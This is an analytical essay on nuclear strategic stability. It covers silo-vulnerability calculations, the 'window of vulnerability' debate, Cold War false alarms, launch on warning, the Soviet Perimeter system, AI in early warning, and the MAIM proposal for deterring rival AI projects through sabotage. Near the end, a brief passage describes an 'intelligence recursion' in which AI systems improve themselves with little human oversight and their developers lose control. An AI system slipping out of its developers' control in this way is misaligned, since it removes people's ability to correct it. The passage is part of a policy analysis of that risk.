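Suppose that an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, that 80 per cent of the warheads work, and that the lethal radius is 300 metres. These numbers do not describe any actual missile. With a CEP of 250 metres, the ratio is 1.2, its square is 1.44, and *P* is 0.63. Because some warheads fail, each has a 51 per cent chance of destroying its silo. A silo therefore has a 49 per cent chance of surviving one warhead and a 24.5 per cent chance of surviving two, so about 245 silos survive. With a CEP of 400 metres, *P* falls to 0.32 and about 550 survive.

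| CEP (metres) | Chance that an arriving warhead destroys the silo | Silos surviving, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | more than 99% | about 40 |
| 180 | 85% | about 100 |
| 250 | 63% | about 245 |
| 400 | 32% | about 550 |
| 700 | 12% | about 820 |

An error of 150 metres in estimating the CEP can thus make the difference between losing three quarters of the force and losing less than half. The warhead's explosive yield matters less because lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield. Halving the CEP therefore helps the attacker about as much as increasing the yield eightfold.

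By the late 1970s, people in the American debate often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy 90 per cent of American silo missiles by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400 missiles. With ten warheads each, those 210 would carry 2,100 warheads, or about two for each American silo. In this example, destroying 90 per cent with two warheads per silo requires a CEP of about 180 metres. More reliable warheads could be less accurate, but if one warhead in five fails, about 40 silos survive however accurate the others are.

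The calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, which favors the attacker. All the missiles of one type might share a guidance fault that shows up only on the untested route over the Arctic to the United States, and most of the attack would then fail at once. The first explosions may also destroy warheads arriving behind them, an effect that planners called fratricide. A cautious leader would want to know how badly the attack might go, not just the average result. Bunn and Tsipis trace the phrase "window of vulnerability" to "simplified calculations" that followed Soviet tests of a more accurate guidance system in the autumn of 1977.

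### The Scowcroft Commission

Nitze had proposed in 1976 moving US missiles at random among many cheap shelters. The Carter administration planned something similar for the ten-warhead MX. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) describes the plan, in which transporters would shuttle 200 missiles among 5,000 shelters along 8,000 miles of special roads. At two warheads per shelter, the Soviet Union would have needed 10,000 warheads to attack the 200 missiles. Nevada and Utah, where the shelters were to be built, opposed the plan.

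President Reagan dropped that plan and in November 1982 proposed putting the missiles in silos so close together that fratricide would protect them. Critics called it "dunce pack", and in December the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 against paying for production. Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. In its *Report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces* (1983), the commission gave these approximate figures for the two sides:

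| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,047 | 1,400 |
| Warheads on them | 2,150 | more than 5,000 |
| Missile submarines | 34 | 62 |
| Warheads on submarines | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Long-range bombers | 330 | 150 |

The commission agreed with Nitze about the silos. It judged that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its land-based force, and that the United States could not do the same to Soviet silos even if it fired every land-based missile. But it thought the silos should not be considered alone. Most American warheads were at sea, as the table shows. And if the attack went only as well as in the example with a CEP of 250 metres, 245 silo missiles would survive, carrying about 500 warheads at the American average of about two per missile.

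The commission also pointed out that the Soviet Union could not destroy both the bombers and the silo missiles before they left the ground. Missiles from submarines near the American coast could reach the bomber bases quickly, while missiles from the Soviet Union took longer to reach the silos. If Soviet planners fired both at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, and the president could use that time to launch the silo missiles. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, the bomber crews would see the attack coming and take off. Having both forces therefore made each safer than it would have been alone.

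This argument works, but its first half depends on the president being willing to launch within minutes of the first explosions. The commission correctly insisted that this would be a launch after an attack, but it would leave the president little more time than launch on warning and have many of the same drawbacks.

The commission largely kept Nitze's view of coercion. It wrote that the Soviet programmes did not in themselves show any plan to attack, but that Soviet leaders who believed they were ahead might "raise the risks in a crisis" in a way the United States could not match. It therefore saw danger in the imbalance between the two sides' abilities to destroy silos and command bunkers, and recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos straight away. This was enough missiles to threaten some hardened Soviet targets but not to attack every Soviet silo, and the commission argued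 that deploying them would not undermine stability.

For the longer term, the commission wanted a small missile that carried a single warhead and weighed about fifteen tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. The small missile could go in a silo or on a vehicle, and would be a much less tempting target than the MX. The commission hoped that it would enter service in the early 1990s. The commission also wanted future treaties to limit warheads instead of launchers, because limits on launchers had encouraged both sides to put as many warheads as possible on each one.

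In *Leaning on Scowcroft*, Miller (1983), who worked on international security at Harvard, called this a clever political bargain and a weak strategy. At least 30 members of the House had to change their votes, and the package gave each group something to vote for: supporters of the MX got their missile, supporters of the small missile got a promise for the 1990s, and supporters of arms control got a promise with no date. Miller thought it quite possible that neither promise would be fulfilled.

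Miller's main strategic objection was that the MX would be almost as vulnerable as the missiles it replaced. Reagan had been saying for five years that the window of vulnerability was real. If it was, the United States was about to put its most valuable missiles where the Soviet Union could most easily destroy them, a point Kent later made with his index. If it was not, the main reason for building the MX had gone. The commission answered that the United States needed the MX as a bargaining chip, since the Soviet Union would not give up large MIRVed missiles for nothing. Miller replied that the two sides had reached agreement in both rounds of SALT despite large differences between their forces, and that 100 MX would hardly balance more than 600 large Soviet missiles. The Trident II missile, due in the late 1980s, would be able to do much the same job as the MX from submarines that nobody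 could find.

Both were partly right. The United States deployed only 50 MX missiles, all in silos, and the small missile never entered service. But START II's ban on MIRVed land-based missiles was close to what the commission had wanted, although the treaty never came into force.

### What the Soviet records show

The commission and Nitze both relied on American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared those estimates with Soviet figures in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. The American estimates had greatly overstated the missiles' accuracy.

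When the Soviet Union first deployed MIRVed missiles in 1974, US intelligence put their CEP at about 470 metres. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency let Team B, a group of outside experts that included Nitze, reassess the evidence. Team B argued that the missiles were more accurate, and later official estimates fell to about 400 metres. According to the Soviet records, the CEP was 650 to 700 metres. The original estimate had therefore already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and Team B moved it further from the truth.

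The next generation of missiles, which the Soviet Union began to test in October 1977, was the one that would supposedly open the window. US intelligence estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres. Even the Soviet figure came from tests over about 6,300 kilometres, and the American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and did not deploy them until 1988.

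Podvig put the Soviet figures into a simple model of an attack with two warheads on each silo. He assumed that 85 per cent of the missiles worked, that no warhead destroyed another, and that a silo failed at a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch. When he used the American figures for accuracy and yield instead, the model gave much the same results as the intelligence estimates of the time, so the choice of model does not explain why his results differed from those estimates.

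In 1981 US intelligence reported that a well-executed Soviet attack could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of US missile silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991, the year it dissolved. He concludes that the window never existed and that the Soviet Union was never able to destroy most of the silo missiles. His own 1991 result does not quite fit the second claim. It would be more accurate to say that Nitze was right about the direction of the technology but about ten years too early, and the argument for a window depended on the timing.

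American analysts also overestimated how well Soviet missiles would survive, which mattered because Nitze's scenario depended on a large Soviet reserve. They thought Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. The strongest were built to withstand 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 per cent of silos could withstand no more than 150. A 1978 US estimate was that about 650 Soviet silo missiles would survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 would have been available for retaliation in 1979, and the number was falling.

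He also argues that the Soviet Union was not trying to build a first-strike force. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials fought over whether to keep their vulnerable missiles, which were useful only in a first strike, or pay for ones that could survive an attack. Those who wanted survivable missiles won, and the Soviet Union then spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles, and guidance systems that would let a missile launch about three minutes after a nuclear attack on its silo. It planned for 6,200 to 6,500 land-based warheads, while US intelligence was predicting about 10,000. In 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, but it resumed the project in 1984.

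Soviet leaders might still have used an advantage if they had had one, but it is hard to see how they could have drawn confidence from a capability their own planners knew they lacked. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the Soviets did not feel secure even when they had more land-based missiles than the United States. Nearly all the officials interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. They were speaking after the Cold War and may have remembered events in a way that suited them, but the accuracy figures and the silo programme are consistent with their account.

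### The American review of 1993

Nobody in Washington could have read Kataev's papers in 1979, but the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found serious faults in the claim without them. In *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, Chelimsky (1993) told a Senate committee that the claim's advocates had overstated the vulnerability in three ways. They ignored the submarines at sea and the bombers on alert, which carried thousands of warheads and which the Soviet Union could not target. They used only the highest estimates of the accuracy, yield and reliability of Soviet missiles, and ignored uncertainties that only a nuclear war could have resolved. They also ignored the American early-warning systems, which would have detected an attack in time for the United States to respond.

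The second criticism is the strongest, and Podvig's figures later confirmed it. The GAO had similar doubts about American missiles. By early 1992, estimates of the MX's accuracy relied on fewer than 25 test launches, some of which used hardware or software different from the operational missile's, and the Defense Department refused to release data on the reliability of its warhead. If the GAO could not be sure how well an American missile worked, Soviet planners can't have been certain about their own.

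Nitze's scenario already assumed that the submarines would survive, so the first criticism is less damaging than it looks. He argued that the president would not dare to use them against cities. The GAO's finding about the Trident II is a better answer to him. Tests showed that the missile was about as good as the MX at destroying hardened targets, while the submarines carrying it remained virtually impossible to detect. The GAO also found that orders reached submarines at sea about as quickly and reliably as they reached silos, contrary to what most people believed. Once the Trident II entered service in 1990, a president who had lost every silo could still have attacked Soviet missiles and bunkers, rather than having to choose between destroying cities and surrendering.

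As for the third criticism, early warning can save the silo missiles only through launch on warning, with all its dangers.

### The window on the other side

Von Hippel argues that the new American missiles meant to close the window, the MX (deployed from 1986) and the Trident II (from 1990), made Soviet and Chinese missiles in silos vulnerable in just the way that Nitze had feared for American ones. This was a worse problem for Moscow than the original window would have been for Washington, because in 1983 the Soviet Union had about 70 per cent of its missile warheads on land, while the United States had about 70 per cent of its own at sea.

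Von Hippel writes that both countries responded by putting many of their missiles on mobile launchers. This can only partly explain the Soviet decision, because the Soviet Union began work on its main road-mobile missile, the Topol, in 1977 and deployed the first ones in 1985, before the MX was in service. Soviet planners had seen for years that stronger silos would not be enough. By 1990 the Soviet Union had 288 Topols, each with a single warhead.

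The American response was in some ways less stabilising than the Soviet one. A mobile missile protects its owner without threatening anyone else's silos, while the MX threatened Soviet silos and was still vulnerable in its own. Nitze had understood this in principle. In 1974 he described an ideal agreement in which both sides scrapped their land-based missiles and built thousands of tiny ones, each too small to destroy more than one silo, though he did not think Moscow would accept it. But he also came to treat stability as something that existed when the United States was ahead, and a Soviet analyst making the same argument about the MX and the Trident II would have had a stronger case than he did.

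### Do states jump through windows?

The arguments above are about whether the window was open. In 1984 the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked in *Windows of Opportunity* whether states take advantage of such windows.

The United States once had a much wider window for a first strike than any Nitze attributed to the Soviet Union. According to The American Prospect, the US military began preparing plans for a preemptive nuclear strike in 1957, based on a growing lead in land-based missiles, and senior officers and intelligence officials presented an assessment of the plans to President Kennedy in July 1961. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that the United States would have a period of outright missile superiority, and Nitze thought it had been clearly ahead from 1961 to 1963. Kennedy did not attack during those years, despite crises over Berlin and Cuba.

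Germany before the First World War is a less comforting case. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so it could have done little to help its ally France. Germany did not attack then, but it went to war in 1914, when its position was worse and its leaders feared that Russian rearmament would soon weaken it further. Fear of being overtaken seems to have mattered more than the size of Germany's advantage, as did a crisis that made war look likely anyway. Some writers now expect the same fear to drive rivals in AI.

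Past restraint does not prove that windows are safe. If an open window carried a 2 per cent chance of attack each year, about two in three windows that stayed open for twenty years would still pass without an attack. Kennedy's restraint is also weak evidence of what a different leader would have done, and Nitze's argument was that Soviet leaders did not think like American ones.

A window of vulnerability can do harm even if the leading side never attacks. The United States' nuclear lead, for example, seems to have helped push Khrushchev into sending missiles to Cuba.

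## The view that warning and command systems are the weak point

A count of surviving missiles leaves out the people and equipment needed to fire them. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several American scholars argued that nuclear war was more likely to start with a failure in warning and command systems than with a calculated attack on silos. Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) and Bruce Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) examined how the superpowers would detect an attack and give orders under fire. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen asked how a conventional war might damage nuclear forces without anyone intending it. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) covered accidents and false alarms.

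### Losing the ability to give orders

Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Pentagon classified one of his later studies of command so highly that nobody has been able to find it. The United States had thousands of warheads but far fewer command posts and communication links, and only one president. Blair was concerned that an attacker who struck these targets might not need to destroy the warheads.

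Kent's index can show how much this matters. The survivable forces in the earlier example had an index of 0.95. If a first strike by either side could also hit the other's leaders and communications, creating an even chance that no order to retaliate went out, the average damage to the attacker would fall from 0.88 to 0.44. The cost of going first would fall from 0.91 to 0.47, and the cost of going second would rise from 0.94 to 1.07. The index would drop to 0.19, half the figure for the forces with vulnerable weapons.

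The even chance is only an illustration, and a cautious attacker would worry about the other outcome. Commanders who had lost contact with their government might fire anyway, and nobody would be left who could agree to stop. A government can make commanders more likely to fire by giving them the authority in advance, known as pre-delegation, but this also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

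Bracken was more worried about how the two command systems would react to each other. Each superpower watched the other's forces closely. If one raised its alert level in a crisis, the other would notice and raise its own, which the first would notice in turn. Commanders would also undo some of the peacetime precautions against unauthorised use, because a weapon that is locked away may not fire in time. Each step would be reasonable by itself, and Bracken compared the result to the mobilisations of 1914. Kent found that alerts make weapons harder to destroy, but they also make them easier to fire, which his index does not measure.

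### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence and at several other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had put a tape for a military exercise into a warning computer. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar caused the screens to show an attack again. The number of missiles shown kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines.

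*Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes a phone call in the middle of the night that told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Burr dates the call to 1980 but attributes it to the exercise tape, which caused the 1979 alarm. The time of the call fits the 1980 alarm better, because the tape ran in the morning.

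People judge an alarm partly by what they expected before it. Suppose two warning systems each detect 99 per cent of real attacks and give a serious false alarm on one day in a thousand, and one sounds an alarm while the other shows nothing. Whether people believe the alarm will depend partly on how likely they already thought an attack was.

| | Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After the second system shows nothing |
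|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

On a calm day, an officer can safely assume that an alarm is false. In a crisis the same alarm is convincing, and only the second check shows that it is probably false, so the officer needs time to make that check. The 9 per cent figure also assumes that the two systems fail independently, but in 1979 several command posts saw the same false attack because they all relied on the same computer.

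Sagan asked whether good organisation could prevent such failures. Some scholars thought that training, strict discipline and backup systems made even dangerous organisations very safe. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, thought that accidents were bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan found more support for Perrow's view. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error meant that the alarm sounded as the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

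In this case a safety device created the danger. An optimist can answer that somebody stopped the aircraft, as somebody caught every other false alarm, and that backups exist for this purpose. No false alarm has ever got past every backup, so we can't tell from the record whether the backups were good enough or the superpowers were lucky.

### The two scares of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

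Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the satellite alarm. But Podvig thinks the alarm was an early step in a longer process, and that Soviet commanders would have looked for other evidence before launching anything. Petrov was therefore probably not the last barrier to a launch, but he kept a false report from reaching leaders who were already nervous.

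That November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. How close this came to causing a real war is still disputed. Just Security's *The 1983 "War Scare" and its Relevance for Strategic Competition Today* presents the case that the danger was serious. The Soviet Union moved nuclear weapons, put aircraft on alert and sent some leaders to bunkers. A later study by President Reagan's intelligence advisory board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried" and that at least some of their forces were preparing to preempt or counterattack.

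A 1984 US intelligence estimate had reached the opposite conclusion, that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles agrees in his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*. There is better evidence that some Soviet air units raised their readiness than that the leadership expected an attack, and an air force can go on alert as a precaution even when political leaders are not alarmed.

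Even if Miles is right about the leaders, the Soviet alerts matter for Bracken's argument because they are the first step in his spiral. The second step, a higher American alert in response, did not happen. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert. The advisory board later thought this was the right decision, made without full knowledge of what was going on.

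### When a conventional war reaches nuclear forces

Posen described a way for nuclear war to begin even if every warning system worked. Suppose NATO and the Soviet Union were fighting a conventional war. NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars to protect its bombers, but the Soviet Union would also need those radars to detect a nuclear attack. NATO navies would hunt Soviet attack submarines in northern waters, where Soviet missile submarines also operated, and might sink missile submarines by mistake. Soviet leaders would be losing nuclear forces and seeing less of the battlefield. They could not easily tell whether these losses were accidental or the start of a disarming attack, and they might decide to use their nuclear weapons while they still had them.

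The US Navy made the risk of escalation harder to dismiss in 1986, when it published a strategy that openly included sinking Soviet missile submarines in a conventional war. The Navy hoped the pressure would help end the war on good terms, but Posen thought the risk was too high.

The same problem could come up today wherever a state uses the same satellites, radars or communication links for conventional and nuclear operations. Cyberattacks add to it, because a government that discovers an intruder in its command network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable it. According to Trinkunas and Lin, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026.

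### The argument over launch on warning

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, but a president who wants to launch on warning has far less time to decide. Much of the half hour is spent detecting the attack, assessing it and reaching the president, and the missiles also need time to launch. A 1975 RAND study found that a Minuteman needed about seven minutes after the decision to reach a high altitude.

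Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, told President Eisenhower in 1959 that good sensors would allow missiles to be launched before an attack destroyed them. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was furious when a general used this argument to ask for warning satellites. According to a witness, McNamara replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead.

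The idea became more attractive in the 1970s, when the satellites were in orbit and people worried about the silos. Harold Brown had suggested in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make attacking the silos risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union. In 1979, as Carter's defence secretary, he supported adding a version called launch under attack to the war plan. Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, also thought it would strengthen deterrence. If Soviet planners expected to hit empty silos, they would have no reason to fire at them, and the United States would never have to carry out the launch.

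William Odom, a military officer on Carter's White House staff, wanted the option cancelled. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that an attack was aimed at the silos. Many of the missiles would also be wasted on Soviet silos that were already empty. Even Nitze, despite his worry about the silos, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under Reagan, attacked it in the *Washington Post*.

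In a directive on nuclear planning, Reagan said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it would do. This is a clever answer to Odom and Nitze, because a bluff may deter an attack without committing the president to anything. But the forces still have to be ready to launch within minutes, and the crews have to practise it, as Blair remembered doing a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. If there were a false alarm in a crisis, the president would have the option to launch and officers trained to carry it out.

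The benefit was also smaller than it looked, because most American missile warheads were on submarines, which did not need to launch quickly. The critics therefore had the better argument in the American case. The choice was harder for the Soviet Union, which kept most of its warheads on land, and Blair believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet and later Russian plans. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the American posture, but neither ended it.

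### Perimeter

Soviet engineers developed another answer to the fear of losing command. The Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. According to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, it worked in three steps after detecting a nuclear attack:

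1. It tried to contact the General Staff.
2. If nobody replied, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders.
3. It fired communication rockets, which broadcast the launch order to the forces.

Accounts disagree mainly about how much people had to do. Some describe a machine that could have started the retaliation by itself. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on command systems, said that the leadership had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis, and that a small crew in a bunker then made the final decision. On his account, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation with better sensors. Horowitz notes that the American system for sending launch orders also ran automatically, but only after a person had activated it.

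Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether an alarm is real, so the system removes the main reason for launch on warning. This is a good argument if the sensors are right about whether nuclear weapons have exploded. It does not depend on the rival knowing about the system, which matters because few people in the West had heard of Perimeter until Blair described it publicly in 1993.

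Some governments may still find automated retaliation appealing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A rival who doubts that a leader would retaliate has less reason for doubt if a machine will do it, but then nobody can call off the retaliation if the machine is wrong.

### AI inside the nuclear systems

Neither Perimeter nor the satellite system of 1983 used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that people have written. Engineers would have to train a machine-learning system for early warning on simulated nuclear attacks, Horowitz writes, because there is no large set of real ones to learn from. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that data from peacetime may differ from data in a crisis, which is when the system would matter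 most. A rival might also feed the system false signals.

People might rely on it anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment over one's own even when there is good evidence that the machine is wrong. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable, but not perfect, automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An officer in Petrov's position who had seen a warning system be right for ten years would find it harder to dismiss an alarm as a malfunction.

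Horowitz does not think governments will necessarily take these risks. Military organisations want weapons that work, test them carefully and dislike giving up control. He argues that a state's choice will depend on its confidence in its second-strike capability. If it is sure it could retaliate after any attack, it gains little from a faster but less reliable system. A state that fears losing its forces or its leaders in the first minutes may accept the risk. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, for example, might be tempted, as might autocrats who distrust their officers.

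The Cold War record gives this argument some support. The United States added launch under attack to its war plan when it was worried about its silos, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared for its leaders. But both countries had large forces, and an outside analyst would have called their second strike secure. Both decisions depended on how confident officials felt about particular weapons, which is harder to predict than the size of the force. If AI makes nuclear forces easier to track, it could weaken the confidence that Horowitz's argument relies on.

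Horowitz also offers a theory of how trust changes over time. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it, and automation bias is at its worst. After some failures they expect too little, even though the technology keeps improving. He calls this a trust gap. In a warning system it is also dangerous, because officers may ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm. With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do, and education can speed this up. A little undertrust may still be useful in a system that detects missile attacks.

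Nuclear warning probably cannot reach the last stage, in which people's trust in a system matches its reliability. Drivers learn how far to trust a navigation app because they find out every day whether it was right. Warning officers can learn how often their system raises false alarms, but they never see how it performs in a real attack. Their trust may therefore be well calibrated for ordinary days but not for a crisis.

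### AI in the rest of the military

For now, most military AI is outside nuclear warning and command systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (June 2026) revisited their article from two years earlier on the opportunities and risks of nuclear AI, and found that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp welcomed as a first step the 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons.

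This is reassuring about machines that launch missiles, but less reassuring about the kind of war Posen describes, which starts outside the nuclear forces. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that in the spring of 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report falsely said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and that one of CNN's sources thought it had almost started a war.

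Biddle's title overstates the evidence. The story relies on unnamed sources, it is not publicly known how the analyst used the model, and boarding a ship is far less serious than nuclear war. Still, a false report got as far as a military operation against a nuclear power, even though people were in charge at every stage.

In a 2026 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that AI can contribute to a nuclear war without launching or recommending anything, because it shapes what leaders see and how fast they see it. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that a rival's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for an attack, though the launchers might just as well be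 dispersing to survive one. Bracken described the same mistake in 1983, and AI could make it happen faster and more often.

Slovic and Lin think better information would not be enough. Slovic studies psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. The two cite a survey experiment in which support for a nuclear strike hardly changed when the expected deaths rose from 100,000 to 2 million, even though participants had accurate figures. They conclude that institutions have to protect leaders from their own worst impulses. In 1989, Paul Davis wanted war games and checklists for much the same purpose.

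Both accounts can be right, because Scharre and Depp describe what the Pentagon has installed, while Slovic and Lin describe how the output could affect a leader who receives it. If they are, a rule that keeps AI away from the launch decision addresses only part of the danger.

### Could AI make warning safer?

Some experts think that keeping AI out of warning systems would be a mistake. Chris McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI should be used throughout nuclear command and control, as long as the president alone decides whether to launch, and that it would greatly help early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives several examples of what AI might do. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected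 launch with that of known missiles, or look for sensor readings that suggest a fault.

The Cold War false alarms are a fair test of these ideas. A fault-detection program would probably have caught the bad chip of 1980, since the reported number of missiles kept jumping. The exercise tape of 1979 would have been harder to catch because its designers had made it look like a real attack, but a program could have exposed it by checking the raw sensor data, as the officers did. In 1983 the satellites were new, and a program with no earlier examples of sunlight reflected from clouds at that angle might have made the same mistake as the older software, perhaps with higher confidence.

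Horowitz's best argument for AI is that it could give the president more time to think, by recognising a launch or ruling out a false one sooner. Even two extra minutes would be a lot for a president who has between three and seven. Whether leaders get to keep those minutes is a political choice, and the one precedent is discouraging. The warning satellites of the early 1970s gave the United States earlier and better notice of any attack, and by the end of the decade its planners had used that notice to make launch under attack part of the war plan.

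## The view that states can deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building a dominant AI system by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that states would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race ahead. They thought this arrangement, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), was already the default between great powers, and that governments should try to make it more stable. American planners added launch under attack to the war plan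 because they wanted to use their missiles before they lost them. Under MAIM, states would threaten to act even earlier, while a rival is still building its system.

### Why a rival's lead would be threatening

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop new missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. They think no single weapon would matter as much as the ability to keep inventing new ones faster than anyone else. Rivals could not rely on promises. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

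They expect the decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. A small early lead could then grow very large. People would oversee little of this work, so the developer might also lose control of the result. Because that would endanger everyone, even the developer's allies would have a reason to interfere.

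The argument applies whichever country is ahead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposers' TIME article presenting the idea to general readers, describes a scenario in which China leads and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that a lead would be so dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other even after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Fearon's reasons are that no state could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys and other precautions. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI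 could therefore still make invading it far too dangerous. If Fearon is right, states have much less reason to risk a war over another state's AI project.

Governments might take the risk anyway. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than what AGI can really do. Their beliefs could also make sabotage less likely. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them. China would then want to spy on American projects rather than sabotage them.

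### The threat and how to stabilise it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind sabotage ranging from covert interference with a model's training, through cyberattacks on data centres, to physical attacks on them. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are very exposed to all of these. Leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

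They recommend several measures to make the threat safer:

- States should agree on an escalation ladder, so that a first response is mild and both sides know what would come next.
- They should tie the threat to particular activities, above all an intelligence recursion, and keep discussing where the redlines are.
- They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
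- They should let rivals check what their data centres are doing, at first through spying and later through agreed verification.
- They should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

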